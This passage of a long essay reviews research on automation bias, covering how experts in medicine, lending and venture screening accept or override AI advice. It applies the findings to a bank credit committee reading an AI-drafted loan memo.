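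In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert moved across the 25% line to the AI's side. These changes corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 right answers wrong. The estimates still became more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Reporting only the average error would have hidden the fact that more of the changes across the line were wrong than right.

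Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at 7% (38 out of 560) and note that earlier medical studies found between 6% and 11%. The 7% understates how often people follow wrong advice, because the 560 include every image on which the AI was right.

The measured rate of over-reliance depends on which decisions are counted. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with an answer and sources from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model offered a wrong one. The physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of those 48. That is 2% of all decisions, but 35% of the decisions in which over-reliance could do harm.

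A trial with deliberately faulty advice found a larger effect on performance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wanted to. Half the physicians got the recommendations as the model wrote them, while the other half got versions with serious errors in three of the six cases.

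Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning scale, compared with 73.3% for those given faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians looked at the AI's suggestions, although they didn't have to.

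The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may come from help the second group didn't get rather than damage from the errors. But three of that group's six cases came with good advice, so the gap on the other three was probably larger.

The most dramatic results come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A hospital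 would be unlikely to keep using a product that was wrong this often, so the experiment measures how radiologists react to a bad suggestion, not how many cancers they would miss in practice.

The best-known experiment outside medicine is Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), which predates ChatGPT. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications. Some worked alone, and others got recommendations from either a better or a worse AI, assigned at random. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time and effort on each application and were more likely to take the candidate the AI recommended. The difference came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, which doesn't fit well with the findings on radiologists.

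### Why people accept wrong output

**Checking takes effort.** Beck and colleagues tested the effect of added effort by making half of their participants type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. The effect was small, and accuracy hardly changed because they also rejected fewer correct figures. But typing one number takes little effort. An analyst who rejects the ratio in the packaging memo may have to find the definition of EBITDA in the credit agreement, rebuild the calculation and explain the change to the deal team, while accepting the ratio takes no time.

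**People feel surer than they should.** In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments in which 1,372 participants solved puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Across the experiments, participants accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to a news report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

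Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had led them to a wrong answer. That is a problem for any review process in which people decide for themselves what to double-check, because they are unlikely to recheck an answer they don't doubt. Rosbach and colleagues found a similar effect in pathologists, whose average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when they had the AI. On images where they felt more confident with the AI, they also moved closer to its estimate. Pathologists who had been confident on their own tended to rely on it slightly less.

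Shaw and Nave's participants were lay people solving puzzles with nothing at stake professionally, so their 73% is no guide to how many errors a credit officer would accept. But in both their experiment and Beck's, people with a more favourable view of AI caught fewer of its mistakes. Beck and colleagues found that this attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. They also gave some participants three wrong figures in a row at the start and others three right ones, which made no difference to how people handled the remaining seven. Participants seem to have kept the opinion of AI they arrived with. A bank that leaves reviewing to its AI enthusiasts may be choosing the people least likely to find errors, though neither experiment proves that the attitude itself is the cause.

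*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that language models make automation bias worse because their answers come with fluent explanations, which seem credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a reasonable concern but found no study that tested it directly. Testing it would mean giving reviewers the same false claim in polished and in clumsy prose.

The evidence on explanations and citations is better. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each source the AI cited supported its answer. Among physicians who started with the right answer and then got wrong advice, 23 of 25 kept their answer when they saw no support in the sources. When they thought at least one source supported the AI, only 8 of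 23 did. Physicians may have taken sources about the right disease as proof, even when those sources didn't settle the question. These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions could explain part of the difference.

The packaging memo could easily produce the same situation. A sentence that puts the ratio at 3.2 might cite the audited accounts, and a reviewer who checks them will find the same net debt as in the memo, $76 million. But the error is in the EBITDA figure, which came from another source.

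**Time pressure can make over-reliance more severe.** Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists ten seconds per image for half of the set. The AI's advice led them to change 19 right answers to wrong ones in each half, but the average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. In a statistical model of all the estimates, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

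Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to settle whether time pressure makes over-reliance more common. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree, and that some found people rely less on automation when time is critical. A countdown also doesn't reproduce the pressure of a busy week well, because committee members can usually choose how to divide their time between proposals. They probably spend the least time on the proposal with the cleanest-looking memo.

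**A better tool weakens the reason to check.** The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study behaved as if they understood that, when the AI was good, spending a few more minutes on an application was unlikely to change the outcome. But they reduced their effort by more than the AI's quality justified.

### What a check is worth

Checking a statement makes sense if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of checking. The expected loss is the probability that the statement is wrong multiplied by what the mistake would cost.

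Suppose an analyst's time costs $120 an hour, so a five-minute check costs $10. If the committee sees a ratio of 3.2 instead of 3.8, it might charge half a percentage point too little interest, which is $200,000 a year on a $40 million loan. If the software gets 1% of such figures wrong, the expected loss is 1% of that, or $2,000. The check is worth 200 times what it costs, assuming that it always catches the error. It would remain worthwhile until the error rate fell below one in 20,000.

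The memo probably also mentions the year the company was founded. If a mistake there would cost the bank $100 in embarrassment, the expected loss is only $1, so a $10 check isn't worth it. A reviewer who doesn't check most of the 60 statements may therefore be acting sensibly, as long as they do check the covenant.

But the analyst doesn't lose $200,000 if the ratio is wrong. Suppose an error would do $500 of damage to the analyst's bonus and reputation. With software that is wrong 5% of the time, the check saves the analyst an expected $25 and takes $10 worth of effort, so the analyst does it. The bank then upgrades to software that is wrong only 1% of the time. The check now saves the analyst only $5, so the analyst stops. Before the upgrade, the bank paid $10 for a check and caught every error. Now the errors go uncaught, and the bank's expected loss is $2,000.

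Could the bank simply pay the analyst to check? Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025), in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. A stripped-down version of the argument goes as follows. The bank can't see whether the analyst checked a figure, only whether an error came to light later. It therefore pays an amount w if no error appears and nothing if one does. Let c be the cost of the check to the analyst and p the probability that the software is wrong. An analyst who checks gets w − c. One who doesn't check still gets w most of the time, because the software is usually right, and so can expect (1 − p) × w. Checking is the better choice only if

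w − c ≥ (1 − p) × w, which simplifies to w ≥ c / p.

If a check takes $10 worth of an analyst's time, the payment needed to get the analyst to do it is at least $200 when the software is wrong 5% of the time, $1,000 at 1%, and $10,000 at 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, the check is worth doing because it prevents an expected loss of $200. But most of the $10,000 would reward the analyst for the software's accuracy, and the bank won't pay that much to prevent a $200 loss, so the check doesn't get done.

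Real analysts aren't this calculating. Many check figures out of professional pride, and a bank can look for signs that someone opened the agreement, which would remove the assumption behind the result. Experiments on incentives have also had mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10%, and it had no clear effect. Shaw and Nave paid for each correct answer and told participants straight away whether they were right. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that these participants were far more likely to overrule the chatbot's wrong answers, though bad advice still lowered their accuracy. Immediate feedback may explain much of that improvement, but lenders get very little of it because a loan made on a wrong ratio can look fine for three years.

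### Experts doing their own jobs

Some researchers think that experiments exaggerate the problem because they use the wrong people. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Among studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend to paid online workers, who had no stake in the tasks and earn more by finishing quickly. Two more used people with relevant training but gave them tasks unlike their actual work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker effects. The four that found no automation bias also tested experts on tasks from their own field.

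The groups add up to ten studies but the total is nine, so the counts are approximate, and a dozen or so studies is not many. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute this to people with no reason to care not reviewing the advice properly. That is probably true of many online experiments and a good reason to discount Shaw and Nave's figures when thinking about credit officers.

It doesn't account for the radiologists or the physicians in Pakistan, who worked on problems from their own profession and still did much worse when given wrong advice. However, their cases were fictional or historical, so a mistake couldn't harm a patient. It is still unknown whether the same people would be more careful with real patients, and nobody can ethically test this by planting errors in real diagnoses.

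Relying heavily on an accurate tool can also be right, and professionals often rely on it too little. In 171 decisions in Chanda's experiment, the physician started out wrong and the AI was right. The physicians kept their wrong answer in 61 of these. In another 17 decisions, they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They therefore lost more than three times as many correct answers by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice. *AI Consilium* describes three randomised trials in which physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI working alone. In the earliest, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. Models have improved a great deal since then, so ignoring them does more harm. A bank that tried only to eliminate over-reliance could end up with reviewers who reject correct warnings, and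 its committee would be no better off than if the software had missed the problem.

Expertise protects people best when they can judge the answer from what they already know. A dermatologist can read a description of a rash and form an opinion before the AI offers one. An experienced credit officer can judge a whole company in a similar way, and would probably question a packaging business with a 60% profit margin. But even after thirty years in lending, the officer can't tell from experience whether this agreement sets the limit at 4.0 or 4.5, because both are normal. The officer knows no more about that than Beck's online workers did about emissions, and has to open the agreement to find out.

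## What experiments on loan decisions show

Loans are useful for studying reliance on AI because researchers can compare a decision to lend with whether the borrower repaid. They have no such outcome for declined applicants. Most of the studies concern consumer or small-business loans, and the AI usually gives a score or a recommendation instead of a written summary. Several found that loan officers lose money by ignoring good advice as well as by following bad advice.

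### A few well-aimed overrides

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which human evaluators first judged loan applications alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied how much the evaluators knew about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators alone or the algorithm alone.

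In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an Arizona State University interview, Tian Lu said the gain came from a fairly small number of cases in which the algorithm was wrong and an evaluator corrected it. The algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually right, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

An evaluator can catch more of an algorithm's errors and still make worse decisions overall by also overriding more of its correct recommendations. Suppose an algorithm gets 90 of 100 loans right. An evaluator who overrides it eight times, six of them correctly, ends up with 94 correct decisions. Another overrides it 30 times, correcting nine of its ten errors but also reversing 21 correct recommendations, and ends up with 78, which is 12 fewer than the algorithm alone.

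The useful overrides tended to occur when the algorithm's output contradicted itself, for example by recommending that an applicant be declined and giving a steady income and a clean repayment record as the main reasons. Wang and colleagues found that this "self-contradiction" made evaluators more likely to disagree with the algorithm and more likely to be right when they did. Evaluators also disagreed more when they judged applicants differently from the algorithm, but those differences did not improve the results.

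Lu said that showing the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed but made their overrides more selective. The collaboration mainly reduced wrongful rejections, without a significant increase in approvals that ended in default. A longer abstract on Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, adds that showing the reasons helped when evaluators had plenty of information about the applicant but reduced the value of the collaboration when they had little. Evaluators with little information may be unable to tell a good reason from a bad one.

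Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found something similar in a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they were given only a large amount of information or only the machine's explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone. Lu and Zhang think the combination made people reconsider the case. Evaluators connected a feature in the explanation with others already in the file, and this sometimes corrected a mistake by the machine. The two experiments share two authors and much of their design, so they are weaker evidence than two independent experiments would be.

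A committee member who gets an AI-drafted memo with the software's reasons but no source documents is in roughly the same situation as the one in which giving reasons did harm. The member can read that the packaging company is a good risk because its leverage is 3.2, but has no source to check that figure against.

### When loan officers add profit

Outside an experiment, a loan officer can also talk to the borrower. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a small-business lender in China that relied on loan officers until 2020 and on a fully automated system from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, an AI model using more than 20,000 variables has recommended whether to approve each loan, along with the amount, interest rate and term. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the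 final decision.

This was not an experiment, because the company used the same process for every loan. Chen and colleagues took 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 and estimated what each would have earned on the AI's terms. Their measure of the officer's contribution was:

deviation in profit = 100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount lent

On average, the officers approved CNY 161,846 (roughly $22,000) at 14.5% interest for 25 months, where the AI had recommended CNY 126,947 at 18.2% for 17 months. The AI had recommended declining about 61% of these loans. Average profit was CNY 13,153 per loan, compared with an estimated CNY 12,109 on the AI's terms. But the average difference in profit was only 0.2% of the amount lent, with a standard deviation of 6.2, and the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

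Chen and colleagues then looked at when the officers contributed more or less. The table shows their results, converted to percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Difference from other loans |
|---|---|
| The officer's notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.5 |
| The notes explain a lawsuit or an unusual cash flow | +0.4 |
| The notes are among the longest 25% | +0.4 |
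| The notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.2 |
| An existing client or an acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.2 |
| The officer and the borrower come from the same place | −1.0 |
| The officer is behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.7 |
| The employee who handled the application works in a remote area | −0.6 |
| The borrower also has loans from other lenders | −1.5 |
| The officer asked for information the AI had already processed | −0.5 |
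| The officer decided just before or after a holiday | −0.4 |
| The officer decided during the busiest hours | −0.2 |

The gains came with what lenders call soft information, which is hard to put into a database. Home-town ties, approval targets and weak supervision of distant staff are agency problems, in which the decision-maker's interests differ from the company's. Chen and colleagues attribute the last four results to fatigue and algorithm aversion, unwarranted distrust of the machine. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model."

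The result on requests for information is weak evidence against opening source documents, though it could discourage reviewers from doing so. Chen and colleagues count it as algorithm aversion when an officer asks for financial statements that the AI has already processed, but a credit committee would call that checking. Officers may also ask for the statements because something about the borrower worries them, so the lower profit could be due to the borrower rather than the request. When Chen and colleagues analysed all the circumstances together, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

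In July 2024, the company began to give loan quality the same weight as the number of approvals when it evaluated officers. Family support and business prospects then added more profit, and home-town ties reduced it less. But the losses on borrowers with several lenders grew, and fatigue began to have an effect. Chen and colleagues infer that the officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended more on loan quality. The company also separated its lending and sales departments around then, so the new pay policy may not explain all of the change.

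Miao Liu (2026), in slides discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects that nobody observed what would have happened on the AI's terms. The estimate assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. Suppose the AI recommends lending 100,000 and the officer lends 200,000. The borrower can't repay the larger loan and defaults, and the company loses 20,000. The calculation assigns a loss of 10,000 to the AI's smaller loan, so the officer's deviation is −5%. If the borrower would have repaid the smaller loan, earning the company 10,000, the true figure is −15%. The method therefore understates the harm when an officer's generosity caused the default.

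Liu also points out that the data contain only approved loans. If officers override a rejection mainly when they have heard something encouraging, soft information will look more valuable than it is. Chen and colleagues answer some of these criticisms in their paper, reporting that very few borrowers failed to repay the principal and that the results were similar for loans with a low risk of default. Still, an average gain of 0.2% is too small to rely on when so much of it depends on assumptions. The differences between circumstances are more believable, especially the large ones.

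In a randomised experiment in car lending, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. Chen and colleagues attribute the machine's advantage partly to its handling of complex cases and partly to the human underwriters' incentive to underprice loans to win business. The experiment did not test whether people using a machine do better than the machine alone. Officers who do worse than the machine on their own could still add something by interviewing borrowers after the AI has done its part.

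### Why a yes or no beat the full score

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested loan specialists who had no information that the AI lacked. They recruited 149 people in the US, with an average of 12 years' experience, to judge real applications to the lender Home Credit. The researchers knew which applicants had repaid on time. Participants earned ten cents for each correct decision, which meant approving someone who had repaid on time or declining someone who hadn't.

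For each applicant, the specialists saw the size of the loan and its repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three credit scores. They practised on ten applications without AI. The researchers then told them how many applicants generally repay, how well they had done in practice, and how the AI worked and performed. The instructions made clear that the AI had used all the information in the application. Each specialist then judged 50 more applications, ten in each of five conditions, with the conditions in random order.

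| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's score from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time, and approving only those with an AI score above 50 would have been right 82% of the time. Specialists who saw the score were about 12 percentage points less accurate than the 50-point rule because they departed from it. They were two points more accurate than without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Showing specialists only a yes or no, with the cutoff at 50, raised accuracy by four points over the full score and by six over no AI. Decisions were also about 7% faster than with the full score.

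A yes or no contains less information than a score, so it could not help someone who used the score perfectly. These specialists gave too much weight to their own impression of the application. The AI had already taken the application into account, so they were in effect counting it twice.

Suppose a specialist thinks an application looks a little weak and so halves the odds of repayment implied by the AI's score. A score of 55 means a 55% chance of repayment, or odds of about 1.2 (55 to 45). Halving those odds gives about 0.6, or a 38% chance.

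| AI score | Odds from the score | Odds after halving | Specialist's estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 38% | Decline |
| 80 | 4 | 2 | 67% | Approve |
| 95 | 19 | 9.5 | 90% | Approve |

The specialist wrongly declines the applicant with 55, who is more likely to repay than not. Suppose instead that the specialist learns only that the score is above 50 and that the three scores are equally common. The specialist then can't tell the three applicants apart, so the best guess for each is the average of the three estimates, 65%, and all three get loans. Most of the improvement in the experiment came from specialists approving good applicants they would otherwise have declined.

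The method can also backfire. If the application looks so bad that the specialist divides the odds by ten, the three estimates become 11%, 29% and 66%. A specialist who sees the scores approves the applicant with 95. One who sees only a yes has to go by the average, 35%, and declines all three. Hiding the score helps only if mild misuse is more common than severe misuse and the threshold is right. With a threshold of 70, the applicant with 55 gets a no. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite a study of online fact-checkers in which simplifying the AI's output in this way did not help.

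The design left no room for over-reliance, because the specialists had no information that the AI lacked. Someone who followed the AI without reading the application would have got the best available result. An officer who does have extra information, such as news that the applicant has lost a job, has good reason to halve the odds, but needs to know first whether the score was 55 or 95. Experience can also reduce the benefit of AI. The less experienced specialists were eight points less accurate without AI, but they gained more from it and closed about half the gap.

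A line in the memo saying that the borrower complies with its covenants is the closest thing a credit committee has to a yes-or-no signal. A yes or no may be enough for someone who can only approve or decline a standard loan, but a committee that also sets the price and conditions needs to know how close the borrower is to its covenant limits.

### Explanations that people avoid

An explanation can improve a decision only if the decision-maker reads it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers for real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that Chan recruited 2,512 people online. Participants saw pairs of unemployed borrowers, one with a predicted default risk below 10% and the other above 90%. They could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and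 approve both. Before deciding, they could choose to see the prediction and an explanation of it.

Some participants earned a bonus only if the loan was repaid, while others got a fixed amount. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which covers an earlier version of the paper, about 80% chose to see the prediction but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more interested in seeing the prediction. They were also more likely to avoid the explanation, by 8.8 percentage points according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*.

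The explanation could reveal that the AI had rated a borrower lower for being non-white or female. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the recommendation, which could cost them their bonus. The extra avoidance faded when Chan hid the demographic details or presented the explanation as purely financial, so people seem to have been avoiding an uncomfortable fact rather than extra reading. An analyst whose bonus depends on closing a deal might be just as reluctant to find out why the software rates the borrower as safe, though Chan did not test that.

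In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when they contained nothing uncomfortable. The AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was behind the rating, the rating was probably too harsh. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan explained this reasoning to them.

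The same logic applies to a committee member who knows that the packaging company's profit fell because it moved a factory. That knowledge gives the member grounds to question the software's poor rating if the rating is based on the fall in profit, but not if it is based on the loss of a major customer. Without the reason for the rating, the member can't tell whether the factory move is relevant.

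### From small loans to committee memos

A credit committee that tries to reduce automation bias by encouraging members to overrule the software more often would probably lose money on small loans. In these studies, it worked better to override when the software's reasons didn't fit together or when the officer had information the software lacked. Committees can get such information from site visits, meetings with management and calls to customers. Large loans tend to have more unusual features than small ones, so a person should have more to add, although none of these studies measured this.

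The evaluators in Wang's experiment made a decision based on the application before they saw the recommendation. The packaging company's risk officer may instead read an AI-drafted memo, form a good impression and then find that the AI's risk rating agrees. If the software produced the memo and the rating from the same documents, this agreement adds almost no evidence, and an officer who takes it as confirmation is counting the same information twice. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists made the same mistake, but here it leads to over-reliance.

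Contradictions are also less useful for catching errors in prose. If one paragraph of the memo puts leverage at 3.2 and a table puts it at 3.8, an attentive reader will ask which is right. But if 3.2 is wrong and the software uses it throughout, no contradiction alerts the reader to the error. None of these experiments tested whether loan officers notice when the AI leaves out a fact.

The closest evidence on AI prose in lending comes from an experiment on borrowers' writing, described on Lu's research page. In it, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model from zero to 75%. When the share was 15% to 30%, qualified borrowers did better and defaults didn't change. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded alike, and the evaluators could learn less from them about who was a good risk. The evaluators put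 in less effort, became more reluctant to approve loans and ended up with a worse set of them. A committee whose memos all come from the same software might also put in less effort, since a weak borrower's memo would be as well written as a strong one's.

Microlenders make thousands of decisions, so they can find out fairly quickly whether a change in their process works. Distinguishing 74% accuracy from 70% takes about 2,000 decisions under each process, by the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power). A committee that decides on 100 loans a year would need 20 years with each process, plus the time for the last loans to fall due.

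## What experiments on investors and deal screening show

Investors often wait longer than lenders to learn whether they were right, because a start-up can take most of a decade to succeed or fail. Researchers therefore use measures they can collect sooner, such as agreement with a panel of experts, a quiz score or the accuracy of an earnings forecast. In several of these studies, the AI gives people written reasons or answers, which resemble a committee memo more than a credit score does.

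### Screening entries at MIT Solve

The experiment most like deal screening took place at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for ventures that tackle social problems. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 people make 3,002 decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. These were real entries to a 2024 competition on health equity, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*. The screeners were 72 experts, who were MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers, and 156 members of a wider community.

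They made the first cut, deciding whether each application met a minimum standard. Some of the criteria were objective, so facts could settle them, and others were a matter of opinion. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, which the researchers assigned at random:

- no AI
- a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry
- the same recommendation with GPT-4's written reasons.

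Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, which covers a 2026 version of the paper, reports agreement of roughly 75% with AI and 54% without it. The 19% is probably a difference in percentage points, since adding 19 points to 54% gives 73%. The screeners without AI never saw the recommendation but reached the same verdict more than half the time, so most of the agreement among screeners with AI would have happened anyway.

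The extra agreement was strongest for rejections. In the earlier version, screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than screeners without it. The written reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry, or failing it on an objective criterion. But when it recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons, and the experts were as easily swayed as the other screeners.

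GPT-4 generates its reasons by the same process as its verdict, so the reasons are not a record of how it reached that verdict. Lane and colleagues treat them as a plausible narrative that fits the verdict. Screeners followed the AI more when the narrative was persuasive and when the AI's assessments agreed across the criteria, so they seem to have taken coherence as a sign that the verdict was sound. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result from another large experiment. Explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI's predictions somewhat more, but hardly changed how often people were right.

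A human reviewer adds value by overruling the AI when it is wrong, which Lane and colleagues call a productive override. In the 2026 version of their study, they found that written reasons from the AI made these overrides rarer. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes their explanation that the reasons work "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification." Mouse-tracking data from the earlier version fit this explanation. Screeners who clicked more when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly if it had given reasons. But a screener who already doubted the AI would probably click more too, so the extra attention may not have caused the override.

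In the 2025 version, both groups with AI made better decisions than people alone, and giving reasons for the AI's recommendation added no further benefit. In the 2026 version, according to Wright, the recommendation improved decisions only when it came without reasons. In the loan studies where explanations did help, evaluators also had plenty of information about the applicant to compare the explanations with.

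The 2026 version also reports the kinds of mistakes people made, judged against the verdicts of four experts. Okoone writes that screeners given reasons advanced fewer entries the experts would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the experts would have advanced. An accuracy figure can hide this shift because it counts both kinds of mistake together.

| | Good companies passed | Weak companies passed | Good companies rejected | Correct decisions |
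|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 15 | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Recommendation with reasons | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

Accuracy is 80% in both rows, but the firm misses twice as many good companies in the second. A lender might still prefer the second row, but a venture firm would not, because meeting with a weak company wastes only an afternoon. Lane and colleagues also saw signs that written reasons led screeners to reject unconventional ideas with high potential, which are the ones a venture firm most needs to find.

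Venture firms face a similar task when they first screen deals. Lane and colleagues cite research that puts due diligence on a typical deal at 118 hours. No firm can spend that long on each of the roughly 100 companies it considers for every investment it makes, so it has to reject most of them quickly, with little information. But the MIT Solve screeners were not investing money, and they were judging ideas for their effect on health equity, not their likely profit. The benchmark was also the opinion of four people, who might themselves have been wrong about an unconventional idea.

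The comparison is weaker for a final committee vote. Members at that stage have fewer proposals, more information and more to lose, so they have more reason to check what the AI wrote. But the MIT Solve screeners had the application on the same website as the recommendation, while a committee member may have only the memo. GPT-4 is also several generations behind current models. A newer model would presumably make fewer bad recommendations and give more convincing reasons for those that remain.

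### Asking a chatbot or reading its answers

A reviewer can also ask a chatbot questions about the documents, which feels more like doing one's own research than reading a finished summary does. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 private investors and found that nearly half used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information. Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, ran three experiments on how asking such questions affects people's view of their own skill.

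In Experiment 1, participants read two companies' earnings releases and answered questions about how the companies had performed. One group could type questions into "FinGPT", a fictional tool that ran on ChatGPT, and watch the answers appear word by word. Another group saw the same questions and answers as static text, and a third had no FinGPT. Croom then asked everyone how well they could answer similar questions without outside help.

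People who typed the questions rated their own ability higher than did people who read the same answers as static text or people who had no tool. Croom found no significant difference between the latter two groups, so the back-and-forth raised the ratings, not help alone. Yet those who typed the questions did worse on a quiz than those who read the static answers.

Croom's explanation is that people who steer a tool lose track of where their own ability ends and the tool's begins, and so credit themselves with some of what it did. To test this further, Croom had everyone type questions in Experiment 2 and varied how interactive FinGPT was: whether it kept up a two-way conversation, how closely its answers followed the question, how fast they came, and whether it used visual or other cues besides words. The more interactive tool again led to higher self-ratings, so typing a question can't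 be the whole cause.

Experiment 3 added an investment decision and used both simple and complex questions, defined by how many steps they took to answer. Interactivity raised self-ratings only for the complex questions, where the tool did more of the work and participants had more to take credit for. People who rated themselves higher were also more willing to invest. Croom assigned the type of tool at random but not the self-ratings, so the evidence that higher self-ratings made people more willing to invest is weaker than the evidence that interactivity raised self-ratings. Still, the result fits earlier research in which private investors with a high opinion of their own ability traded more aggressively and did worse as a result.

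Croom held the answers constant, which makes the comparison fair but removes the best reason for using a chatbot. A member who suspects that the packaging memo has left something out can ask a chatbot about covenants, but can't ask a static summary. The experiment shows only that people learn less from a given set of answers when they have asked for them. A member who asks three good questions may still know more than one who reads a memo that omits the covenant. But that member may then believe they could have found the answers in the credit agreement themselves, even though they never opened it.

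In a recent experiment, Anthropic had 50 analysts evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative using its coding agent. The analysts had to make several choices between two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Anthropic decided at random which option the agent would favour and didn't tell the analysts. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) reports that the analysts went along with the agent on almost all of these choices, and that about half of those surveyed later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's.

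Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. But deal memos involve many choices like this, such as which companies to compare the packaging company with and whether to treat a weak year as an exception. If the software makes these choices and the analyst remembers them as their own, the analyst will defend them to the committee as independent judgement.

### Richer reports and worse forecasts

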